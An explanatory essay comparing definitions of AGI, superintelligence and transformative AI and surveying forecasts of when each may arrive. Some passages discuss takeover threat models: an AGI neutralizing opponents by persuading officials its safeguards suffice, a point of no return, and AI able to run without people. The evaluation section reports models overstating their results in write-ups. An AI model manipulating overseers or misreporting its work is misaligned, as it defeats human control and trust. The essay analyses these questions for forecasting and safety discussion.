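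Aguirre has two grades below full AGI, one for AI that performs like a typical person and one for AI that performs like an expert at most tasks. Superintelligence ranks above full AGI and must outperform the combined expertise of humanity. Keep the Future Human suggests that the bare minimum would be many full AGIs running at 100 times human speed with excellent coordination. Dealing with superintelligence would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilization.

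| System | Genewein and colleagues | Aguirre | Bostrom (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the median adult at most cognitive tasks | AGI | Weak AGI | Not superintelligence |
| Matches the top experts at everything | Between AGI and superintelligence | Full AGI | Probably not superintelligence |
| Far better than any expert at everything, but worse than a large research field | Between AGI and superintelligence | Full AGI | Superintelligence |
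| Far better than large groups of experts at everything | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |

The third system has a different description in every column, though everyone cited in the table would agree about what it can do. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level in every area is arguably a kind of superintelligence, but they don't name it because they don't need to.

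The higher someone sets the bar for AGI, the smaller the gap between AGI and superintelligence. *Human ≠ AGI* sets it so high that the gap between people and AGI is far greater than the gap between AGI and superintelligence. A prediction that superintelligence will follow within a year of AGI is therefore cautious on Aguirre's scale, where AGI already includes the best of every human expert. On DeepMind's scale, the same prediction means that AI will go from matching the median adult to outperforming entire research fields within a year.

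Companies have used the word more loosely. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows its users well and helps them pursue their own goals. That November Microsoft's AI division, led by Mustafa Suleyman, said it was working toward "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits they set. Neither definition sets a minimum level of capability, so Meta could sell a "personal superintelligence" that doesn't meet the standard in any row of the table. The US government's new use of the term for AI in general has even less to do with capability.

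### Does superintelligence mean near-omnipotence?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like Lee, do not. Mowshowitz quotes this in *The Three AI Pills*, along with a sharper version from the commentator Adi, who accuses many people in AI safety of a motte-and-bailey. When challenged, Adi says, they defend the modest claim that AI research will eventually produce something better than people at nearly everything, then return to the more ambitious claim that it could do practically anything once the challenger has left.

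In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than we are, and went on to say that all sorts of theoretically possible technologies could then be developed. But the definition only compares the machine with people. Whether it could develop those technologies also depends on how hard they are and how long they take to test. A machine could be a hundred times better than us at medical research and still need decades to stop people from aging, because it would have to wait to see whether its patients aged.

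Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks the reverse mistake is more common. Someone says that superintelligence will soon far outperform people, and a critic answers that it would not be omnipotent and concludes that it would be a more or less normal technology. The conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI could be far more capable than the best human without being omnipotent. Adi agreed that the critic's argument is equally wrong. Mowshowitz thinks critics often assume that because an ability has an upper limit, people are already close to it.

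One of his examples is an online post arguing that no AI, however good, can turn lead into gold. The writer Ramez Naam quoted the post and called it "overall correct". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that turning lead into gold is entirely feasible. Physicists did it in 2025, at a cost that makes it pointless. Another exchange was about whether an extremely persuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles within ten years for under $50 billion, using existing construction methods. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said no. Mowshowitz thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI could, but that it would take over the government of California as a side effect.

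The railway is the better test because everyone agrees that the engineering is possible. Ball and Mowshowitz disagree about whether enough intelligence can overcome lawsuits, permits and reluctant officials. Nobody has good evidence about whether a machine far more persuasive than any human could do so.

A superintelligence would certainly have some limits. According to Genewein and colleagues, it could not send signals faster than light or solve problems that no program can solve, and it would have to wait for the results of any experiment it couldn't simulate. But they add that such limits rarely show whether a particular feat, such as curing aging or restoring the climate, is possible. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the assumption that a clever enough agent could excel at anything by exploiting the world's regularities. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*,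 first written in 2016, finds real limits to prediction but argues that they leave AI plenty of room to surpass people.

Even perfect intelligence can't make up for missing information. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 bills, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the bill for each "yes". By the thirteenth bill any intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time, but on the thirteenth "yes" the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots the player. AIXI, with the same evidence, would presumably also say "yes" and be shot, while someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live.

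How much omnipotence matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A promise that superintelligence will cure aging depends on its absolute ability. If the problem takes fifty years of clinical trials, being smarter than every doctor won't bring the cure next year, so Lee's doubts count heavily against such promises. A warning that people could lose control of a superintelligence depends mostly on its ability relative to people's. The best chess programs beat every human even though they still make moves that a perfect player would reject.

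A big enough head start can cancel a difference in skill, though. A strong human chess player who starts with an extra queen and two rooks will beat the best program. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the police. Mowshowitz thinks a superintelligence would overcome these advantages, and that it could do so with abilities humans already have, such as persuasion, used faster and at a larger scale. Someone could agree with him about how intelligent the machine would be and still think people's advantages would be enough for them to win.

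## Do definitions based on effects work better?

Some writers avoid both "AGI" and "superintelligence" because they care more about a machine's effects than about how it compares with people. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei calls AGI an imprecise term that has picked up "sci-fi baggage and hype". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that tests AI models, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the term "practically begs to be watered down", since systems that are fairly general and fairly intelligent already exist. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that words like AGI suggest only humanlike or very general systems deserve concern, when much narrower ones could change society just as much.

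Their replacements are not all effect definitions, though. Several describe an ability that the writer chose because of the effect it ought to have.

### Transformation, growth and science

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky was helping to decide what Open Philanthropy should fund, and wanted to know how large the effects of AI could be in an extreme case. He compared them with the largest changes in history. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

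- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of human labor.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

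Karnofsky names a year, which avoids a problem with OpenAI's charter, where the list of valuable work changes as machines take it over. He points out that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. A system that could do most of the jobs of 2016 would meet the detailed definition, but it would not cause any transition if every government banned it.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divide transformative AI into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most areas, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also shifts measures of human well-being as sharply as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore matches their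 "radically transformative AI", and a reader who misses this could mistake a forecast of change on the scale of electricity for one on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Economists have a more measurable version. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes recoveries from disasters. If output fell from 100 to 60 and then rose to 90 the next year, it would have grown by 50% but still be well below the threshold of 130. At 3% growth, output doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in less than three.

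Karnofsky later proposed a narrower target in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, which he calls PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is one AI system, or a collection of them, that could automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". His argument that this could be the most important century in history requires only something that ends the shortage of minds working on new ideas, whether or not it is AGI. But the definition doesn't specify how much faster science would go. AI that could replace every scientist but cost as much as their salaries might meet the definition and hardly change the pace of discovery.

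Amodei defines "powerful AI" by a longer list of abilities. The model is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It can use everything a remote worker can use, more skillfully than the most capable humans, and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The theorem-prover described earlier wouldn't qualify, because it can't run a shop on its own.

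Amodei used his definition as a starting point for asking what AI would do in the following five to ten years, and he reuses it in *The Adolescence of Technology* to specify the level of AI that worries him. He treats the effects separately, because even a country of geniuses would sometimes have to wait for experiments and clinical trials. Two people can therefore agree that powerful AI has arrived but disagree about how soon it will cure cancer.

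### Two milestones for people worried about AI takeover

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should plan their careers around the point of no return, the day when those working to make AI safer lose most of their power to reduce the danger. He had often heard people plan around the date when AI might take over the world, but the point of no return could come years before any AI holds political power.

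In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals are about to release their own. The other two involve much weaker systems. Narrow AI might make so much money that slowing it down becomes politically impossible, or persuasion tools might leave the public too divided to take any warning seriously. He adds that people may lose their influence gradually rather than on a single day.

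Cotra's milestone is self-sufficient AI. She defines it as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into chips and construct buildings to house them. Eventually they would have to invent new technology as the old sources of energy and materials ran out. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and self-sufficiency matters to that question because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. She warns against waiting for this milestone before acting, since AI might control the world while still depending on people for physical work.

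| Term | Type of definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, short version | Effect | A historic transition has to happen |
| Transformative AI, detailed version | Mixed | AI can qualify by the jobs it could do or by the change it causes |
| Three levels of transformative AI | Mixed | AI needs only the potential to cause irreversible change |
| Explosive growth | Effect | Only world output counts |
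| PASTA | Capability | AI needs the skills, whatever the pace of discovery |
| Powerful AI | Capability | AI needs the skills, the speed and enough computers |
| Point of no return | Effect | It depends on what people can still do |
| Self-sufficient AI | Mixed | AI needs the skills, and the robots and factories must already exist |

### An AGI without effects, and effects without an AGI

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. Suppose this system does every intellectual task as well as the best experts, including running a shop for a month. Its developer keeps it on isolated computers, and nobody else is close to building one.

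The machine would meet even the strict capability definitions of AGI. But at $10,000 an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, so no shop would hire it, and it would have no visible effect on growth. If everyone died, its electricity would soon fail, and while people were alive they could still reduce the risk by switching it off. It also fails Karnofsky's test for jobs, which takes cost into account. It isn't "powerful AI" either, because a million copies would cost $10 billion an hour. Only Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition might include it, because of its wording, since an expensive machine in a locked room still has potential.

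In Kokotajlo's story, the AGI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, perhaps by helping to convince the government that its safeguards are good enough. The point of no return then passes while the AGI is still too expensive to transform the economy.

Suppose instead that one program designs materials for fusion reactors and another controls the reactors. Within twenty years energy is almost free. People turn seawater into fresh water on a huge scale, farm the deserts and make fuel out of air, and historians compare the change with the industrial revolution. Neither program can read a letter or take a customer's order, and both would score close to zero on mental tests designed for people. Together they count as transformative AI under Karnofsky's short definition. They would probably not cause explosive growth, though, because people would still have to do most of the work that turns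 cheap energy into goods.

This second case is less familiar than the first and has only partial historical support. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused change on the scale of the industrial revolution, though clusters of technologies did, in combination with other changes in society. They add that AI may be unusual because it is a method that produces many technologies.

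### Laws, prices and habits

The expensive AGI fails the effect definitions because of its price and its owner's decisions, and both could change overnight while its abilities stayed the same. The effects of real systems also depend on more than their abilities. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI were still muted in February 2026. Epoch AI attributes this gap at least partly to the limits of the benchmark. Slow adoption would produce the same gap, so the effects alone don't show whether the models are weaker than they seem or firms are slow to use them.

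Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs and when it actually does half of them. It estimates a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Two forecasters who both expect the ability in 2030 could therefore disagree about the effect, with one expecting it in 2032 and the other in 2045.

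Work also changes in response to AI, which can distort the measurement. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers scoring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it can handle. One project, LangChain, had 1,654 open requests at the time. If AI handled 1,000 of them, only the 654 it couldn't handle would stay open, and its score would drop to zero. Counting the requests AI has already closed avoids this problem, but shows only what happened in the past.

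One fix is to define AI by the effect it would have if laws and habits didn't slow its adoption. Cotra once defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. At today's growth of about 3%, that again means about 30%. No statistical office could check whether software met this definition, because the growth it describes is hypothetical.

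Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI depends on adoption as well as ability, which she calls "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, because it would save them money and time. They don't face the regulation that a hospital does, and she doubts that anything will delay them by more than a couple of years once AI has the ability. Someone who expects a thirty-year delay disagrees with her about the future of industry, and she thinks a forecast should show that disagreement.

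This is a good answer for her purpose, but it wouldn't help a company decide how well to guard a new model. A thief wouldn't wait for the model to be widely used, so the company needs to know beforehand what the model can do.

### Could AI run the world's factories by 2036?

In January 2026 Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably would within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine, she defended the ten-year forecast against Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who doubts that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. They use the same definition and still disagree by decades. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

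Cotra's main route depends on robots. Companies already build humanoid robots by the thousand, and she thinks they are not very useful mainly because of their software, not their hardware. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a broad range of material. She expects the same to happen with physical work, so that one general-purpose system can mine, build and repair. AI companies also want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so whoever automates chip production will profit.

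She sees a second route that might avoid the need for factories full of robots. Superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Cotra finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks it might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

Lee's doubts come from reporting on machines that worked well and then spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo has working driverless cars but will need years to replace most taxis. A humanoid robot is harder to build than either, because it has to pick up objects without crushing them and keep working for years at a reasonable cost. Lee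 thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the 100 million or more robots that could replace people.

He also argues that much industrial knowledge isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because particular workers know which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge because it is valuable, and that an AI that learns quickly could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

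The first reply depends on how profitable it is to replace these workers, and Lee questions whether it is. He suspects that the factories have already automated most routine work and keep people for the repairs, though he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. The second reply is plausible for a single machine, but an AI population on its own would have to relearn thousands of such jobs before its chips and power plants wore out.

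They also discussed a halfway stage in which AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work it can't. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough, but Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because this work is scattered around the world and has to be done on site, for example at a mine in Chile.

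Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If demand surges at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million. The main shortage is of precision gears for the joints.

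Making 10 million robots a year that each last five years would eventually produce a workforce of 50 million. If each robot wore out after a week and nobody could repair it, only about 190,000 would be working at any time. So production alone doesn't rule out Cotra's date, but Lee is right that durability matters as much as output. Her date also requires robots good enough to cause the explosion in demand, and the calculation assumes they will exist.

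Progress in robotics over the next few years could change both Cotra's and Lee's minds. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the output of humanoids and the progress of general-purpose robot software, and would push back her date for the robot route if the software stagnated. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoids became cheap, reliable and easy to repair faster than he now predicts. The humanoids wouldn't even need good hands, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

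Cotra and Lee interpret progress in specialized robots differently. Cotra counts any robot that takes over part of chip or power production as evidence for her view. Lee expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialized machines, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the whole operation. If robotics advanced quickly but few of the robots were humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.

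### Can an effect serve as a warning?

Nobody can test self-sufficiency without removing every human, and other effects are also hard to test, though less so. Statisticians can confirm explosive growth only after the AI that caused it has been at work for a year or more. Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily come before such growth. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products and build factories. But a single AI might be able to control a political faction from behind the scenes even if it costs a million dollars a day.

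Kokotajlo offers a historical analogy, which he calls far from perfect. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse it. Yet world output was still on roughly its ancient trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. The example shows that power can change hands long before economic growth changes noticeably. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly warn that radical change might come without a smaller transformation before it.

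Kokotajlo's own milestone is no easier to spot in advance. He accepts this, and says he prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. That is reasonable for planning a career, where a rough date is enough to rule out a project that pays off in thirty years. A government that wants to know when to act needs something it can observe, and Kokotajlo considers the market value of the leading AI companies a better guide for this than growth.

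In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides progress toward self-sufficiency into stages, according to how much an industry's output would fall without people. In farming the drop has always been 100%, because tractors and harvesters do nothing by themselves. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as it would in chess.

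Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year, but would make only 30 without its human staff and 20 without its AI. It has passed adequacy, because 30 is more than zero, and parity, because losing the AI would reduce progress by 80 units and losing the people by only 70. It would reach supremacy if the AI alone made more than 100 units. Cotra applies the stages to AI research and AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. Research should reach them first, and she thinks it is already very close to adequacy.

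The stages give people something to track years before AI could survive alone, though the earliest, adequacy, is hard to observe. Cotra expects nobody to notice when it arrives, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. A company could test for adequacy by keeping its researchers away from their work for a few months and measuring what the AI achieved without them, but it would risk falling behind its competitors.

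## Is it near under every definition?

The dates forecasters give for different definitions run from 2027 to the next century. But many people who say the label doesn't matter think AI will soon meet every definition worth arguing about. Their best evidence is the steep trends in what models can do.

### How far the trends reach

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had horizons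 of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

If that pace continues, the wait for any longer horizon is easy to calculate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours, or about 9 months away, so models would manage month-long tasks by September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours, or about 22 months away, so they would manage year-long tasks by the fall of 2028. Ngo thought an AI that beat experts at year-long tasks would beat people at basically everything.

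The calculation assumes a constant doubling time. At METR's older estimate of 7 months, a working month would be 18 months away and a working year more than three and a half years. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, and that share can't grow forever. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

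The starting point is also uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. Success half the time is also a low standard. At 80% reliability, Astra's 12-hour horizon shrinks to 70 minutes. If the newest models show the same proportional drop, they will reach a horizon of one working month at 80% reliability about a year later than at 50%.

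A bigger assumption is that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how they differ. A program scores every task, no task involves other AI agents, and few tasks require a model to use a limited resource efficiently or penalize it for a mistake. Running a shop differs on nearly all these points. A shopkeeper has to negotiate with suppliers, has a limited budget and may lose a customer after one broken promise. A horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks therefore wouldn't show that a model could run a shop for a month.

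Agents do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The horizon on OpenAI's own research is therefore about three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do, and by a growing margin.

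Naam seems right about the present level, but a ninefold gap is just over three doublings, so it delays an exponential trend less than one might expect. If OpenAI's three hours also doubled every 3.6 months, its agents would be able to handle tasks that take a working month by the summer of 2028. The company's data are also compatible with slower growth. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length they could manage at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. If it doubled only every seven months, they would reach a working month in early 2030.

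The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of ability, because the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out two months before. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. But no score on the index corresponds to AGI, so the trend can be used to estimate future scores but not when AI will meet a definition.

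In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any such scale can support claims about how fast AI is improving. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but nobody knows whether ten points on an AI index represent the same gain in ability at the bottom as at the top. Progress that forms a straight line on one scale may therefore curve sharply on another. The results also depend on the choice of tests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

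### Can AI do AI research yet?

Many of the people with the shortest forecasts expect AI to take over the research that improves AI. On November 5, 2026, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The estimate had a wide range, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress.

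OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The intern does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents already put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labor, but they rarely do high-level planning.

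Two tests from 2026 examined how well AI models do when nobody plans the work for them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found but the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they can invent one.

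Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had each paper's authors grade the results. The agents, which ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, extra computing credits, and web access.

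The agents read the literature, set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without any human help. But one paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, a strong reject, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The graders complained of bizarre experimental choices, unsupported conclusions and prose so hedged that it hid what the agent had found. In dozens of rounds of reviewing their own drafts, the agents never recommended acceptance, yet they kept pursuing the same unpromising ideas. When outside review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Neither agent spent half its budget, and one declared the project finished seven hours early.

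Two papers are a very small sample, and the models have since improved. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and because they had answered the same question themselves, they may have been harsh on an approach unlike their own. Even so, the agents' own reviewing makes it hard to blame the result on unfair graders.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. A company can make faster progress if agents do the engineering while people choose the experiments, but it can't dismiss the people until agents also choose well. In Epoch AI's small-scale test, models had the chance to improve AI by trial and error, as Patel hopes they will, but made little use of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that even agents with good judgment might have to wait for more computing power or for data from real-world experiments.

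### How the wording of a question moves the date

In a 2023 survey published in 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would match people. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Others estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

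Logically, the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that were better and cheaper at every task could also do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, attributes the difference to full automation also requiring economic deployment. But the occupations question asked when occupations could be automated, which can happen long before any firm automates them. The tasks question, given in full in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, also excludes deployment, instructing respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

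The 69-year gap therefore seems to come mostly from what respondents imagine. "Every task" may bring to mind a long list of separate problems, many of which AI can already solve. "All occupations" more likely brings to mind the hardest jobs, such as running a hospital, and everything that could go wrong in them. Nobody had to reconcile the two dates, because different people answered the two questions. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that earlier surveys found the same pattern.

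Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, asking how likely something is by 2040 may give a different forecast from asking in which year it becomes 50% likely. The analysts' methods matter too. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine all the curves. The 2047 date depends partly on how they do this.

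The 2023 survey's median for every task was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, and its median for all occupations was 48 years earlier. These forecasts are now old, but in early 2026 the 2023 survey was still the newest large one that Sarma and colleagues could cite for these dates.

The AGI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, list specific tests. The "weak" version asks for a system that passes several tests on a computer, while the "strong" version adds physical work, such as assembling a model car. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait for such milestones has fallen from 50 years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. Counted from 2025, that puts them around 2030, far earlier than the survey's date for every task. But a list of tests is much easier to complete than "every task", and a machine that could build the model car might still order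 too much stock for a shop.

### Dates for successive milestones

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during that year. The group forecasts several milestones separately:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
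- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would let it automate all white-collar work.

The group used to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive by using METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon it would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the group switched mainly to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Unaided programmers have an uplift of 1, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this excess grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1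 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

The forecast depends heavily on the uplift it starts from. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR suspected this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the Automated Coder by a year, to spring 2029.

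Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although they advocate slowing it down.

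Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds the direction of this change sensible but thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's report, considered a stronger milestone, Amodei's "powerful AI". It gave this about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027 but thought it more likely than not within ten years.

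The table includes some forecasts from earlier sections for comparison.

| What has to happen | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Karnofsky | 2021 | About 2060 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| All occupations automatable | Other AI researchers in the same survey | 2023 | 2116 |
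| AGI by a list of tests, including robotics | Metaculus | 2025 | About 2030 |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | December 2025 | May 2031 |
| Superintelligence | AI Futures Project | December 2025 | July 2034 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 |
| AI that could survive without people | Cotra | January 2026 | Before 2036 |
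| AI that could survive without people | Lee | 2026 | About 2076 |

The definitions account for only part of this spread, since Cotra and Lee use the same one but give dates at least forty years apart. But the nearest dates are all for AI that does intellectual work, especially AI research. Someone who accepts the whole November forecast could still think that robots able to run the world's mines and chip factories are decades away.

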